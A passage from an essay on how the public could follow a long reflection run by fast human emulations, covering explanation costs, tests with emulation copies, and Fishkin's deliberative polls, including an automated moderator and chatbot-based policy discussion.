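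The anticipatory use suits the long reflection best, because few people have views about dividing up distant galaxies, and some of the choices can't be reversed. It also requires the least trust, because outsiders can check a warning for themselves, such as one that a certain launch would settle the ownership of a galaxy. It might also be quick, since the emulations' first ten years would pass in less than four days of clock time.

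Contesting a settled opinion requires an explanation, but how long an argument takes to explain depends little on how long it took to find. A computer can take months to find the two prime factors of a large number, but only moments to multiply them and check the answer. If the emulations discovered that two popular beliefs contradict each other, they might need only a page to show it.

Long chains of judgement are harder to explain. If an argument has 20 independent steps and a listener has a 95 percent chance of accepting each, she has only about a 36 percent chance of accepting them all. Even a careful, open-minded listener could therefore reject the conclusion. Some changes of view may not come from an argument at all. An emulation that has lived for a century beside people who remember being cruel might judge cruelty differently, and reading a summary could not give someone else that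 experience.

The organisers could use fresh copies to measure how far apart the deliberators and their originals are. They might give one group of copies a week of explanation, another a year and a third ten years, with dissenting emulations presenting the opposing case. A year-long course would take less than nine hours of clock time. If most copies came to agree within the week, the public could reasonably expect to follow the argument. If agreement took ten years, people would know that ordinary public debate could not reach the conclusion, even if it was correct. The main reason to include the dissenters is that the test cannot be used to distinguish good teaching from skilful manipulation.

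### Bringing the public along

All of these procedures restrain or examine the deliberators. The gap would also shrink if the public deliberated, as Lafont wants.

The obstacle to such procedures is scale. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes a persistent choice between serious deliberation for a few people and superficial participation for many. Public comment periods on new regulations, for example, attract huge numbers of submissions but little discussion among the people who write them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* discusses Fishkin's version of the problem, a "trilemma" in which broad participation, meaningful deliberation and equality conflict.

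Fishkin's team has tried to ease the problem by automating the moderator. Their online platform, which Goyal and colleagues describe, puts people in video rooms, typically in groups of 5 to 12. It shows a queue of speakers and gives each up to 45 seconds. Members vote on when to move to the next item, and afterwards write and rank questions for a panel of experts. The 2022 poll with Meta used the platform in 19 languages.

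The 2021 climate poll also ran on this platform, in 104 groups. On 22 of the 27 questions that divided the parties most, opinions changed significantly compared with the control group. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more. Participants rated the automated moderator at least as highly as earlier participants had rated human ones, so a shortage of trained moderators need not limit the number of groups. However, a country with 50 million adults would need five million groups of ten.

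The effort might have lasting benefits. Fishkin and colleagues argue that the political engagement they found a year after the Dallas weekend is a reason to extend deliberation to many more people. In *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?*, Fishkin draws on 150 applications of his method and suggests that it could spread to schools, companies and ballot measures.

Mass deliberation has not happened yet, though. The October 2025 poll in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* had 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. Such polls also recruit a cross-section of people and usually pay them. An open invitation to the whole country would mostly attract people who already care about politics, so the participants might be less representative than a sample of 500.

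The replies to Lafont summarised in the Journal of Deliberative Democracy's *Democracy without Shortcuts* propose several solutions to this problem. Fishkin's Deliberation Day would be a national holiday, making it easier for busy people to attend. Mark Warren would hold many mini-publics on different subjects, so that people could follow the ones they cared about and trust the rest. Ronald van Crombrugge favours an assembly that citizens can call by petition, with public consultation and a parliamentary debate built in.

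A conversation with a chatbot would be much cheaper than any of these. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, about 44 percent of the people who discussed policy said the discussion had changed their views. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not shrink, whereas in the original Deliberative Polls it had narrowed by an average of 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. Private study may not replace hearing from the other side in person. And if millions of people prepared with the same few chatbots, any slant the chatbots shared would reach all of them.

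Even a public that deliberated eagerly could not keep up with emulations running at full speed. Someone who spent two hours a day on the subject would put in only 219 hours while the emulations lived through 300 years. If the emulations ran at ten times real time, the same person would put in about 21,900 hours, more than ten years of full-time work, which might be enough to follow most of the argument. But the deliberation would take 30 years, so a person copied at 45 would be 75 when it ended.
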